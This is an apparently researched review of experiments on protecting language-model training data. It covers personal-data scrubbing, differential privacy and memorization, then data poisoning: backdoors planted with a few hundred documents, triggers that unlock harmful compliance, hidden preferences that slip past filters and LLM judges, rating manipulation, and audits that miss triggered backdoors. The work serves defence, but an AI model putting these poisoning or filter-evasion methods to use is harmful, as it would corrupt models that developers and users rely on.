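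Scrubbing barely changed general measures of quality. Perplexity rose from 2.37 to 2.47 on the medical data and from 2.25 to 2.37 on the legal data. But scrubbing harmed performance on tasks that require personal data, such as editing a user's letter or listing clinics near the user's home. The share of replies to such requests that were free of placeholders fell from 100% to 64.3% on the medical data and 84.8% on the legal data. In the other replies, the model wrote a label such as "person" where the doctor's name belonged, even though the user had just supplied the name.

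The 100% is unsurprising, because a model that has never trained on placeholders is unlikely to write them. The test also doesn't check whether a reply without placeholders contains the right name. Still, a letter addressed to "person" is useless, and the problem barely showed up in perplexity. Realistic substitutes would probably prevent this failure, but Furukawa and Oprea tested only placeholders.

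They did not attack the scrubbed models, so their study measures the drawbacks of scrubbing and what it misses, but not how much leakage it prevents. The fine-tuned model cannot have memorized email addresses that Presidio removed from every conversation. However, more than a third of the city mentions remained in the training data, and it is unknown how many an attacker could have recovered.

### How one person's data affects another's

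After cleaning a dataset, developers usually go on to add new data, retrain, and delete the records of people who opt out. Any of these steps can change the risk to the other people in the data. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, studied this by inserting Enron email addresses into Wikipedia articles, each address exactly once. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the articles and, after each tenth of the training, prompted the model 25,000 times with snippets of web text. They found similar patterns with Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2B.

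Some email addresses that the model did not output soon after training on them became extractable after it trained on other text. In some settings, these made up as much as a third of the memorized addresses. The later text usually shared words with the address. For instance, training on passages about other people called Petra might make petra.voss@example.com extractable. When Borkar and colleagues deleted later passages containing names from the affected addresses and repeated the training, all but 10 of 177 addresses stopped leaking. A model that passes a leak test can therefore fail it after further fine-tuning, even on data about different customers.

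Adding personal data also increased the risk to the data already there. A model trained on half of the addresses revealed 57 of them, while one trained on all of them revealed 283, about five times as many. Borkar and colleagues also tracked the same tenth of the addresses through every version of the dataset. When the model chose its words partly at random, as chatbots usually do, these addresses leaked up to about 7.5 times as often after the other nine tenths were added.

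This result suggests that an imperfect scrubber protects the addresses it removes and also makes the ones it misses less likely to leak. A scrubber that removed a random 90% of the addresses would leave the same dataset as the smallest one in this experiment, and the remaining addresses would leak perhaps a seventh as often as they would have in the full set. Real scrubbers don't miss addresses at random, so the benefit may be smaller in practice.

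Targeted removal worked less well. Borkar and colleagues extracted what addresses they could, deleted those from the dataset, retrained from the original model and attacked again with the same prompts. The retrained model leaked addresses that had not leaked before. They needed four rounds of deletion before the attack extracted nothing, and other prompts might still have extracted more. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. To rule out chance, they retrained five models on the unchanged data, and these leaked fewer new addresses than the models retrained after deletions. The newly exposed addresses had already been close to leaking, since the original model could predict them more easily than addresses that never leaked.

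The idea came from *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022), in which Carlini, Papernot and colleagues studied image classifiers, not language models. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small labelled pictures, and ranked the pictures by how easily a membership inference attack could identify them as training data. Then they deleted the 5,000 most exposed pictures and retrained. Before the deletion, at a very strict false-positive rate, the attack identified 1.5% of all the training pictures but only 0.1% of the 45,000 that were kept, so deletion should have made the attack 15 times less successful. After retraining, it identified 0.6% of those 45,000, roughly a twofold improvement.

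Carlini and colleagues ruled out several explanations, including measurement noise, the smaller dataset and duplicate pictures. Their best guess is that removing the strangest pictures makes the next strangest stand out, so the model memorizes those instead.

These results are evidence against protecting people one at a time, whether by honouring opt-outs or by deleting whatever a leak test finds. They are weaker evidence against scrubbing a whole corpus, because that removes most of the details that could leak next. In the email experiments, fewer addresses in the training data meant fewer leaks overall, although the risk to particular people sometimes rose.

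### Removing repeated text

Deduplication removes repeated copies of the same text but leaves personal data in place. In 2022, Lee and colleagues found that duplication strongly increases memorization, and Kandpal and colleagues found that a passage's leakage grows faster than its number of copies. Lukas and colleagues later found a weaker effect for personal details in fine-tuned models, where a name that occurs twice as often leaks about twice as often. Furukawa and Oprea found no consistent relationship between repetition and leakage, but details in their data occurred fewer than ten times, compared with up to 100 times in earlier work, and their attacker had to match each detail to the right person.

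Removing exact copies of documents doesn't remove personal data that is repeated across different documents. The plumber's signature described earlier is on several hundred web pages. If those pages all differ, a tool that deletes duplicate pages would leave the mobile number on every one. The tool would need to find short passages that recur inside otherwise different text.

Borkar and colleagues came closest to testing this when they deleted passages that shared names with the leaking addresses. This worked for 167 of 177 addresses, but they knew which addresses they were trying to protect. A developer with a million addresses to protect would have to delete every passage containing a common first name. None of these studies trained the same language model with and without near-duplicates and compared the personal data that leaked, which is the comparison a developer would need.

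Deduplication also does not protect details that occur only once. Lukas and colleagues found that such details could leak from undefended models, but not from those trained with differential privacy. When Li and colleagues tested details that each occurred once in the court judgments, the fine-tuned Llama-2 completed 10.4% of names and 19.2% of places. It had been trained on the judgments for four passes, so each of these details was in its training input four times. Training for several passes therefore restores some of the repetition that deduplication removes.

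### What differential privacy costs in practice

The extra computing for fine-tuning is small. Li and colleagues measured about 1.2 times the usual computing per example with Llama-2 7B. Scrubbing added even less, taking 0.04 seconds per example, compared with 0.59 seconds for ordinary training.

Pretraining with differential privacy requires much more computation. The noise in each update does less harm when the update averages over more text, so Google trained *VaultGemma* on about 518,000 sequences (about 530 million tokens) per update. Across 100,000 updates, the model processed roughly 53 trillion tokens, about four times the size of the dataset. Training ran on 2,048 of Google's own AI chips, and Google shortened the sequences to make such large batches practical.

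To test VaultGemma for memorization, Google gave it 50 tokens from each of about a million training passages and compared its output with the next 50. Google found no matches, even when it allowed a tenth of the text to differ. Every version of Gemma trained without differential privacy had memorized some training text. VaultGemma was trained with differential privacy, and Google had also filtered some personal information out of the data beforehand, as it did for the ordinary Gemma 2 models.

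VaultGemma's low score on factual questions, described earlier, was part of a broader loss of performance. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending for a passage, it scored 39%, compared with 61% for the non-private Gemma 3 model of the same size and 48% for GPT-2 from 2019. VaultGemma was still the standard example of a privately pretrained model in September 2026, when *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) found that it wrote less accurate articles than the ordinary Gemma models.

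Ramesh and colleagues also examined fine-tuning by training GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model whose original training data ends in 2020, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. These included 124 articles about AI products and related topics, most of which could not have been in the original data. They had the fine-tuned model write articles on those topics, split its answers into separate claims and used another model to check each claim against the real article.

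With ordinary fine-tuning, 37.7% of GPT-J's claims were correct. With differential privacy, this fell to 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. GPT-J without fine-tuning got 32.9%, so at ε = 8 the model had learned almost nothing about the new topics. On science articles, whose subjects partly overlapped with GPT-J's earlier training data, the drop was smaller, from 56.1% to 53.5%. The automated checker often disagreed with human judges, but five graduate students who rated a sample of the claims also found more unsupported claims from the model trained with differential privacy.

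The likely cause is that differential privacy limits how much a model can learn from any one record, which protects a patient's diagnosis but applies equally to the release date of a chatbot. Ramesh and colleagues found that a model trained this way learned a fact only if it recurred several times, and under stricter privacy settings not even then. The model tended to invent something in place of the missing fact. It kept what it had learned before the private fine-tuning, which suggests using differential privacy to teach a model a style or a task rather than new facts.

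Their results also cast doubt on the small loss in performance that Li and colleagues reported. On science topics, the private models often had better (lower) perplexity than the ordinary one but got more facts wrong. A rise in perplexity from 7.53 to 8.02 is therefore weak evidence of whether a legal assistant still gets its cases right.

Differential privacy doesn't always reduce measured leakage. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that on a small set of pathology records, attacks recovered more personal details from a model fine-tuned with differential privacy than from one fine-tuned without it. The paper suggests that the noise added in training made the model less coherent, so it produced more memorized or invented names. This result is consistent with the guarantee of differential privacy, which doesn't ensure fewer matches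 than ordinary training.

Private fine-tuning also does not protect data that the model memorized before fine-tuning. Google warns in the VaultGemma report that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security, because the label applies only to the fine-tuning data.

### The results side by side

The leakage figures below cannot be compared across studies because the studies measured leakage differently. Lukas and colleagues let the model write freely, Li and colleagues supplied the preceding words, and Google looked for long verbatim passages rather than personal details specifically. Perplexities are also comparable only within a study, since they depend on the model and the test text.

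| Method and model | Leakage, before and after | Usefulness, before and after | Main caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank masks, GPT-2 Large (Lukas and colleagues) | 23% → 0% of details in court judgments | Perplexity 9 → 16 | The same taggers scrubbed the data and looked for leaks |
| Scrubbing, Llama-2 7B (Li and colleagues) | 24.2% → 4.0% of attempts | Perplexity 7.53 → 14.01 | Some successes may be guesses |
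| Type labels, Qwen-2.5 7B (Furukawa and Oprea) | Not measured; 38% of locations stayed in the training data | Replies without placeholders: 100% → 64.3% (medical), 84.8% (legal) | Synthetic personal data |
| Private fine-tuning, GPT-2 Large (Lukas and colleagues) | 23% → 3% of details in court judgments | Perplexity 9 → 14 | Protects single sentences; weaker on health reviews |
| Private fine-tuning, Llama-2 7B (Li and colleagues) | 24.2% → 3.2% of attempts | Perplexity 7.53 → 8.02 | Perplexity can hide factual errors |
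| Private fine-tuning, GPT-J (Ramesh and colleagues) | Only the formal limit, ε = 8 per 512 tokens | Correct claims on AI topics: 37.7% → 31.6% | An automated checker judged the claims |
| Blank masks and private fine-tuning, GPT-2 Large (Lukas and colleagues) | 23% → 0% of details in court judgments | Perplexity 9 → 16 | The same taggers scrubbed the data and looked for leaks |
| Private pretraining, *VaultGemma* | Some memorization in all ordinary Gemma models → none detected | HellaSwag: 61% → 39% | The ordinary model in the HellaSwag comparison is a later generation |
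| Deleting text that overlaps with known addresses, GPT-2 XL (Borkar and colleagues) | 177 → 10 late-emerging addresses | No figure | Requires knowing which addresses to protect |

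## Experiments on filtering poisoned training data

Unlike a tool that scrubs personal data, a poison filter has to work against attackers who try to evade it. To test a filter, researchers add poisoned examples to a dataset, run the filter, and count how many it catches and how many clean examples it wrongly flags. The more informative experiments also train a model on the remaining data and check whether the planted behaviour appears. This check is needed because an attack can still work after a filter removes most of the poison, and can fail even when the filter misses half of it.

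### How little poison is enough

How much poisoned data a filter can safely miss depends on how much an attack needs. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team included researchers from the AI company Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI.

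"Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples" describes an experiment with 72 models pretrained from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones were trained on proportionally more text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, intended to plant a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training text.

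Souly and colleagues chose gibberish as the backdoor's output, which is a nuisance rather than a danger, because they could measure it during pretraining, without further training for a specific task. They did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they describe earlier findings on that question as inconclusive. In a separate experiment, they found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

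Another experiment tested a more harmful behaviour in fine-tuning, where a trigger made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with dangerous requests it would otherwise refuse. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the training data. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the attack's success.

Despite these results, a filter that misses some poisoned documents can still help. In the theory section's example, the filter left 50 of 1,000 poisoned documents in the data, which would probably be too few for the gibberish backdoor. If an attack needs 250 documents to get through, the attacker must plant about 5,000 when the filter has 95% recall, but only about 263 when it has 5% recall.

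Souly and colleagues did not measure what share of their poisoned documents a filter would catch. The documents contained long runs of gibberish, so a simple check for fluent language would probably have found most of them. An attacker who wants a subtler behaviour has no reason to include gibberish.

### How the filters work

Five kinds of defence appear in the experiments below:

- A word-frequency check compares how often each word occurs in the suspect dataset and in a trusted one, then flags examples containing words that are unexpectedly common.
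- Anomaly detection on embeddings turns each example into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It flags examples that lie far from the rest or form an odd cluster.
- An LLM judge is a second model that reads the examples and decides which look suspicious.
- Paraphrasing doesn't detect anything. Another model rewrites every example, in the hope that the poison depends on the exact wording.
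- A trained classifier learns the difference between clean and poisoned examples, so the defender needs samples of the poison to train it.

Draganov and colleagues tested all five in *Phantom Transfer*. They ran the word-frequency check and the judge in two versions. In the basic version, the defender suspects poisoning but knows nothing about the attack. The informed version assumes knowledge that few real defenders would have. The word-frequency check gets a clean copy of the same dataset for comparison, and the judge gets a description of the attack's method, its target and the model that wrote the poison.

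### Attacks that filters catch

Before testing their own attack, Draganov and colleagues ran the filters on older attacks. The most conventional of these was a backdoor with an unusual trigger word, taken from a public benchmark. Both basic filters caught 100% of the poisoned examples. The word-frequency check flagged no unpoisoned examples, and the judge flagged 6% of them, partly because some were objectionable even without the trigger.

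The two informed filters gave different results on some of the subtler poison. Both caught every example in a dataset of facts that push a model towards adopting Hitler's persona. In a dataset built around Israeli dishes, the informed judge caught all the poison, while the informed word-frequency check caught none. The researchers also rebuilt two attacks in which a harmless-looking reply, such as the name of a flower, stands for the answer to a hidden multiple-choice question. A judge with the codebook removed all 1,035 coded examples in each dataset and none of the 1,035 ordinary ones, though a defender without the codebook might do much worse.

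Filtering has also worked well on pairs of images and text. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) builds on the observation that a small amount of poison can change a model only if the poisoned examples all push it the same way. The examples therefore tend to share something, such as one phrase attached to pictures that have little in common. The filter looks for such patterns across the whole dataset instead of checking whether each pair is plausible. Across 19 attack set-ups, it removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. When models were trained on the remaining data, the attack's measured effect was at most 1% in 13 of the 19 set-ups.

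The filter failed against some attacks designed to evade it, and it removed data from datasets that contained no poison. Several of its measurements compare an image with its text, which is impossible in a text-only dataset. Its high recall therefore may not carry over to language models.

### Subliminal learning

*Phantom Transfer* builds on a finding that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 and published in *Nature* in 2026. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the experiment, they told a "teacher" model to be obsessed with, for example, cats, and then had it continue lists of numbers. They trained a "student" model on the numbers alone. The student sometimes started to favour cats, although the training data never mentioned them. They called this subliminal learning.

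*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes two precautions in its design. A filter first removes any output that refers to the trait, even subtly. A control student then trains on numbers from a teacher that was not instructed to have the trait, so the researchers can separate the effect of the trait from the effect of training on numbers.

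According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), the instruction leaves statistical signals in the teacher's output, and the student picks up the trait by training on them. Researchers disagree about what the signals are. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) lists several competing explanations, including patterns that run through whole sequences and links between particular tokens.

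Cloud and colleagues mostly failed to pass a trait between different base models through subliminal learning, so it at first seemed to have limited use for an attacker. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* cites later work in which ordinary language, unlike number lists, carried a trait from one model family to another.

Another objection, made in the title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, is that the effect depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains a small add-on and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. If so, a developer who retrains all the weights may be at less risk. The objection is also relevant to *Phantom Transfer*, whose open models were all fine-tuned with LoRA. Its GPT-4.1 models were fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its procedure.

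### A planted preference that filters missed

Draganov and colleagues replaced the number lists with short answers to about 52,000 everyday requests, the kind of data a company might really train on. The teacher's hidden instruction was to favour Catholicism, Joseph Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, but the answers look ordinary. In the pro-UK set, one answer explains an API as "A software intermediary," and another converts 15 degrees Celsius to 59 Fahrenheit.

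No word-frequency check or judge caught more than 5.8% of the examples in any of the four datasets. The basic judge caught between 0.1% and 1.2%, less than the 7.8% it had wrongly flagged in a clean dataset. Some of the informed judge's catches were reasonable, such as a reply to a grieving pet owner that began "Oh, love, how dreadful", which sounds British.

Draganov and colleagues then trained models on the filtered data and asked each one 50 questions such as "Name your favourite country". The table gives the share of answers that named the target. Models trained on clean data hardly ever named it. For comparison, the researchers also made a version of each dataset by removing a random 10% of its examples instead of filtering it.

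| Model and target | Random 10% removed | Informed judge | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1, Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1, Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1, UK | 50% | 56% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, UK | 36% | 32% | 52% |

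With only 50 questions, a ten-point difference in a single row could be chance. Averages over the eight rows are more reliable. They were 58% after random removal, 51% after the informed judge and 36% after paraphrasing. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions from both defences marginal. That is fair for the judge, but paraphrasing removed more than a third of the effect. Paraphrasing still left most models with a strong planted preference.

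Four anomaly detectors based on embeddings did no better than the judge. After the training data was filtered with each one, GPT-4.1 Mini still named Reagan in 64% to 82% of its answers. The classifier, which was trained on real samples of the poison for the same four targets, eliminated the preference for Stalin, but the other three preferences remained at rates between 34% and 56%.

An important limit of these results is that every training example was poisoned, except in some follow-up tests. When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean data, the attack's success depended on the proportion of poisoned examples, whereas in Souly and colleagues' experiments it depended on their number. A set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. The realistic threat is therefore a supplier who provides most of a fine-tuning set, rather than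 a stranger who plants a few hundred web pages.

The attacker also had an unusual advantage, because Draganov and colleagues had already discarded every answer in which GPT-5.1-mini detected any fondness for the target, and the judge they tested afterwards ran on the same model. Low detection is to be expected when an attacker can try out data on the defender's own filter. A stronger or different judge might catch more.

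The attack's strength was also hard to predict. In a test that targeted 30 public figures, training raised the share of answers naming the target by at least 20 percentage points for only eight of them, even on the largest of three student models. For five, including Pablo Picasso and George Orwell, the share did not change on any of the three models.

All the experiments fine-tuned models on short answers, and the planted behaviour was mostly naming favourites. Nobody has shown in this setting that the same method could plant a habit such as writing insecure code. The researchers read the examples and found them harmless, but did not run a formal test with human reviewers.

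### Why judging examples one at a time fails

A dataset can look suspicious as a whole even when each item in it looks innocent. As a simplified example, suppose an ordinary model writes "bin liners" instead of "trash bags" in 10% of its answers about rubbish, and a model with a hidden pro-British bias does so in 12%. A single answer that mentions bin liners gives a judge almost no evidence about which model wrote it, because the second model is only 1.2 times as likely as the first to use the term.

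In 10,000 such answers, though, the ordinary model would use the phrase about 1,000 times, give or take 30, and the other model about 1,200 times. Anyone who counted would know the dataset had a problem, but not which answers to delete. Deleting all 1,200 would remove a harmless phrase and leave all the other words that the second model overuses.

The trained classifier sorted examples into five groups, one clean and one for each target, and got about 30% right, compared with 20% for guessing. Single examples carry some signal, but too little for reliable filtering.

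Counting across the whole dataset isn't enough either, because the defender has to know what to count. The word-frequency check counts across the dataset, but it picked out features such as code formatting, which had nothing to do with the poison. Even two clean datasets differ in thousands of small ways, and a difference introduced by poisoning can be smaller than these. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn during pretraining to associate certain turns of phrase with certain subjects, so phrasing alone can convey a preference. They have not identified which features do this.

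### Poison that makes a model leak

Besides making membership inference easier, poisoning can expose the training text itself. Furukawa and Oprea (2026) asked in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* whether someone who contributes a few examples to a shared fine-tuning set can make the model reveal what other people contributed. The attacker in their experiments sees only the model's written output.

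In one experiment, researchers added 100 poisoned examples to 5,040 ordinary ones, all of them questions and answers about mathematics or coding, and measured the share of other contributors' questions they could recover almost word for word. For Qwen2.5-14B, the share rose from 2.4% without poison to 8.4% with it on one dataset. The effect varied widely between models and datasets. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose only from 2.3% to 2.8% on the same dataset, but from 1.9% to 6.1% on another.

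In a more restricted version, the attacker could only chat with a model whose provider saved the conversations for training. In this setting, Qwen2.5-14B leaked 3.5% of the questions on the first dataset, still more than without poisoning.

Furukawa and Oprea tried three anomaly detectors and an LLM judge on the mixed data. They scored each with F1, a number between 0 and 1 that combines recall (the share of poison caught) and precision (the share of flags that are correct). Most set-ups caught no poison. The best detector scored 0.378, with 39% recall and 37% precision, but only when run on the answers alone. It caught nothing when run on the questions alone. The researchers had set it to flag 2% of the data because they knew that about 2% was poisoned, which a real defender would not know.

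The judge scored 0.024. Only 1.7% of its flags were correct, and since 1.9% of the examples were poisoned, picking examples at random would have worked about as well. The judge was instructed to assess quality, relevance, safety and confidentiality, and the poisoned examples were acceptable on all four. Even the best detector would probably not have prevented the leak, because removing 39 of 100 poisoned examples leaves 61, and in a separate test with Qwen2.5-14B, Furukawa and Oprea found that 50 examples caused as much leakage as 100.

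None of the filters used information about the attack, which makes this a weaker test of filtering than the one in *Phantom Transfer*. Many of the poisoned examples shared a recognisable format, and a defender who had read the paper could search for it. The main experiments trained the models on the text of the questions as well as the answers, which isn't standard practice. Training on the answers alone reduced leakage, though the poison still increased leakage in most cases. The leaked material was exam-style problems, so the experiments don't measure how much personal data an attacker could obtain this way.

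### Poisoning through user feedback

Many chatbots have buttons for rating an answer, and providers use the ratings to train later versions to give answers that people like. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested whether one ordinary user could abuse these ratings. Their simulated attacker could write prompts and rate the replies, but could not write the replies that the model later trained on. They used Zephyr-7B, a small open model, and 2,000 ratings, 10% of them malicious.

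On multiple-choice questions, the attack raised the share of answers endorsing an invented animal from 5% to 65%, and the share endorsing fake financial news from 34% to 81%. As in Souly and colleagues' experiments, the absolute number of malicious examples mattered most. With 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 honest ones, the model still picked the fake news 73% of the time. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so routine quality checks would not have detected the attack.

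People rarely ask chatbots multiple-choice questions, however. When Hillel and colleagues asked open questions about the animal or the news, the model went back to its original answers. False answers appeared only when 5,000 of the 10,000 ratings were malicious, and then in 16% of replies. Insecure code was an exception, as the model wrote code with a known security flaw in 60% of open-ended programming tasks with just the original 200 malicious ratings. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to teach it a new falsehood.

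Other experiments have found a similar gap between what a model learns to prefer and what it writes. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports training models on pairs of better and worse answers, with 10% of the pairs poisoned to encourage negative opinions about AI. The models came to prefer the attacker's answer in nearly all the poisoned pairs but only partly carried this over to new prompts. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), a study of poisoned preference data, attacks failed whenever the poison affected the model that scores answers during training too weakly. Planting negative opinions was generally harder than planting positive ones.

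The training method also matters. When Hillel and colleagues switched to another common preference-learning method, the effect was far smaller, at 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones. They describe the two methods' results as comparable, but an operator would have reason to prefer the second method. The experiments used 7-billion-parameter models and simulated feedback. Commercial providers may also have safeguards that outsiders cannot test.

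### Rules for contributors and records of origin

User policies could help here, though they would work differently from those that protect private data. A developer can restrict who supplies training data or feedback, record each item's provenance (where it came from and what happened to it afterwards), and accept only signed datasets. Draganov and colleagues recommend verifying provenance in high-stakes uses. None of the studies in this section tested these measures, so the case for them rests on reasoning about how they would apply to the attacks above.

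A digital signature lets a buyer check that nobody has changed a dataset since the supplier signed it. This protects against someone who swaps the file on a download server, but the signature is still valid if the supplier poisoned the data before signing.

Provenance records have a similar weakness. A record stating that Gemma-3 wrote the answers in the pro-UK dataset would be true but wouldn't reveal the poisoning, which came from the instructions Gemma-3 had received. The record would have to include those instructions, and a dishonest supplier would leave them out. Pretraining text can be poisoned even when its source is reputable. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. A record that correctly named Wikipedia as the source wouldn't show the manipulation.

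Rules about who may contribute data are easiest to apply in fine-tuning, where a company chooses its suppliers. But attackers could still infiltrate the outside contractors who often write fine-tuning examples, as Souly and colleagues point out. Rules of conduct offer even less protection for user feedback. The attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* only typed prompts and rated answers, as all users are invited to do. A provider could forbid dishonest ratings in its terms but would struggle to recognise them.

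Provenance would be most useful for grouping training examples by supplier, so that a developer can compare suppliers. A slight bias that is undetectable in one answer may show up across 10,000 answers from the same supplier. If a supplier turns out to be malicious, the developer can delete everything it sent without identifying which examples are poisoned.

Grouping also makes it possible to limit how much each source contributes, although the right limit depends on the attack. Limiting each supplier to a small share of the dataset should weaken an attack like *Phantom Transfer*, which depends on the share of the data that is poisoned. It would do little against the backdoors of Souly and colleagues, because 1% of a 100,000-example dataset is still 1,000 examples. Against those backdoors, and for feedback, the limit would have to be a fixed number. If a provider counted at most five ratings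 per account, an attacker who needed 100 would have to run 20 accounts, which is an obstacle but not a large one.

### Auditing the model after training

If filters cannot find the poison in the data, a developer can look for its effects in the finished model. Draganov and colleagues propose such audits as a supplement to filtering and tested three kinds on models with a planted preference for Reagan. The automated tool Petri uses one model to question the suspect model and another to grade the conversation. A pre-fill audit starts the model's answer with words such as "My loyalty is to" and has the model finish it. In direct questioning, the auditor asks the model what it likes or is loyal to, and GPT-5 judges the replies.

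Petri barely distinguished poisoned models from a clean one. With default settings, the four poisoned models scored between 6.2 and 7.8 on its ten-point scale of how much attention a model needs, and the clean model scored 6.4. Pre-fill audits raised an alarm in every run on one poisoned model and in 60% of runs on another, but also in 40% of runs on the clean model.

Direct questioning worked best. The judge flagged a problem in 100% of runs on the poisoned models and 30% of runs on the clean one. It was much worse at identifying the problem. It correctly identified a planted preference in only 10% of runs for GPT-4.1 and in none for the open model OLMo-2. The only clean model in the comparison was a Gemma-3, so the judge's false-alarm rate on an unpoisoned GPT-4.1 is unclear.

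The audits did far worse once the preference had a trigger. Draganov and colleagues trained a second set of models on half-poisoned data to favour Catholicism mainly when the prompt mentioned Reagan. Direct questioning raised an alarm in 20% of runs on GPT-4.1, 10% on GPT-4.1 Mini and none on OLMo-2, compared with 10% on the clean model. The figure was 80% on Gemma-3, but the judge never identified a backdoor or mentioned Reagan or Catholicism. As in the loan example, an auditor who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to include it in a prompt.

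Inspecting the model's weights might avoid this problem, because they must store the planted behaviour whether or not anyone triggers it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports using only the changes that fine-tuning made to a student model's weights to identify traits the student had picked up subliminally. The method does not require the training data, so it could work even when a supplier refuses to share its records, but it does require the original model and the changes made to it. A company that fine-tunes an open model has both, but a customer who rents a finished model through an online service normally has neither.

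## Experiments on cleaning prompts and retrieved text

Cleaning the training data does not protect what people type into the finished model. According to *Redacting Personal Data* (2026), an application sends each prompt to the model's provider and writes it to a log, and a well-run system also stores it on a monitoring platform for debugging. Software can remove personal details from a prompt before the provider receives it, which protects the user. It can also remove hidden instructions from a document before the model reads it, which protects the model and anyone relying on its answer.

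### Masking a prompt and restoring the answer

Suppose a woman types this into a chatbot:

> I'm Halina Brzeska, 58, and I run the only bakery in Port Ellary. Dr Osei put me on 5 mg of warfarin after a blood clot in March. Can I take ibuprofen for a sore wrist? Please also draft a message to Dr Osei about it, with my number, 07700 900142.

A redaction tool on her own computer would handle the prompt in four steps:

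1. A pattern rule finds the phone number, and a tagger finds the two names and the town.
2. The tool replaces them with "Person 1", "Person 2", "Place 1" and "Phone 1". Both mentions of Dr Osei become "Person 2", so the model can tell that they are the same doctor.
3. The tool sends the masked prompt. The model warns that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding for someone on warfarin, and drafts a message from Person 1 to Person 2.
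4. The tool searches the answer for its placeholders and puts the real details back.

Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) tested a tool of this kind in *LLM-Redactor*. The tool keeps the list of replacements in working memory and discards it after each request. If the program crashes, the user gets an answer full of placeholders, which the researchers consider better than leaving a file of secrets on disk.

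The provider still learns that a 58-year-old who runs the only bakery in some town takes warfarin and had a clot in March. If the tagger doesn't recognise Port Ellary as a place, the prompt describes exactly one person, even without her name. Masking more would hide her better but would soon spoil the answer. Without the word "warfarin", the model would have no basis for a warning about ibuprofen. A detector that wrongly flagged "5 mg" would do similar damage by removing her dose.

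Some tools use realistic substitutes instead of placeholders. *SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) describes one that would change Halina Brzeska to, say, Ruth Amsel and restore the real name in the answer. The tool keeps two copies of the conversation, one with the real details for the user and one with substitutes for the provider, because chatbots resend the earlier conversation with every new message. A tool that cleans only the latest message would send the real details in earlier messages again each time.

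Substitutes can make an answer wrong in ways that are hard to notice. If Halina asks which pharmacy near her is open late and the tool has replaced her address with one in another town, she gets directions to the wrong place. For requests like this, SurrogateShield keeps the street and shifts the house number by two to eight, unless the message mentions a sensitive subject such as HIV or domestic violence. A false month for the blood clot would be harder to notice, and medical advice can depend on how long ago the clot occurred.

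### How much the tools miss

Agyemang and colleagues generated 1,300 prompts from templates and marked 4,014 sensitive details in them. On the prompts about people, Microsoft's tool Presidio combined with pattern rules caught every email address, phone number and social security number. It missed 6% of addresses, 12% of people's names and 26% of organisation names. It also missed 80% of employee numbers, but caught them all after the researchers added one rule describing the numbers' format. A company that knows its own formats can add such rules in minutes.

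Results were much worse for other kinds of prompt. The table shows the share of sensitive details that reached the provider fully or partly.

| Kind of prompt | Pattern rules alone | Pattern rules and Presidio | Local answering, redaction and rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text with personal details | 81.2% | 15.3% | 0.6% |
| Configuration files with passwords and keys | 52.1% | 31.8% | 6.4% |
| Company code | 90.5% | 58.5% | 31.3% |
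| Descriptions that identify someone without a name | 100% | 95.0% | 43.6% |

These figures somewhat overstate the leakage, because Agyemang and colleagues counted a detail as partly leaked if any four consecutive characters of it survived. In the last column, a small model on the user's computer answers the simple requests, and the tool redacts and rephrases only the others. The small model answered 94% of the prompts that contained personal details, because the templates were so simple. The 0.6% therefore comes mainly from sending fewer prompts. The researchers did not compare the small model's answers with those of a large one.

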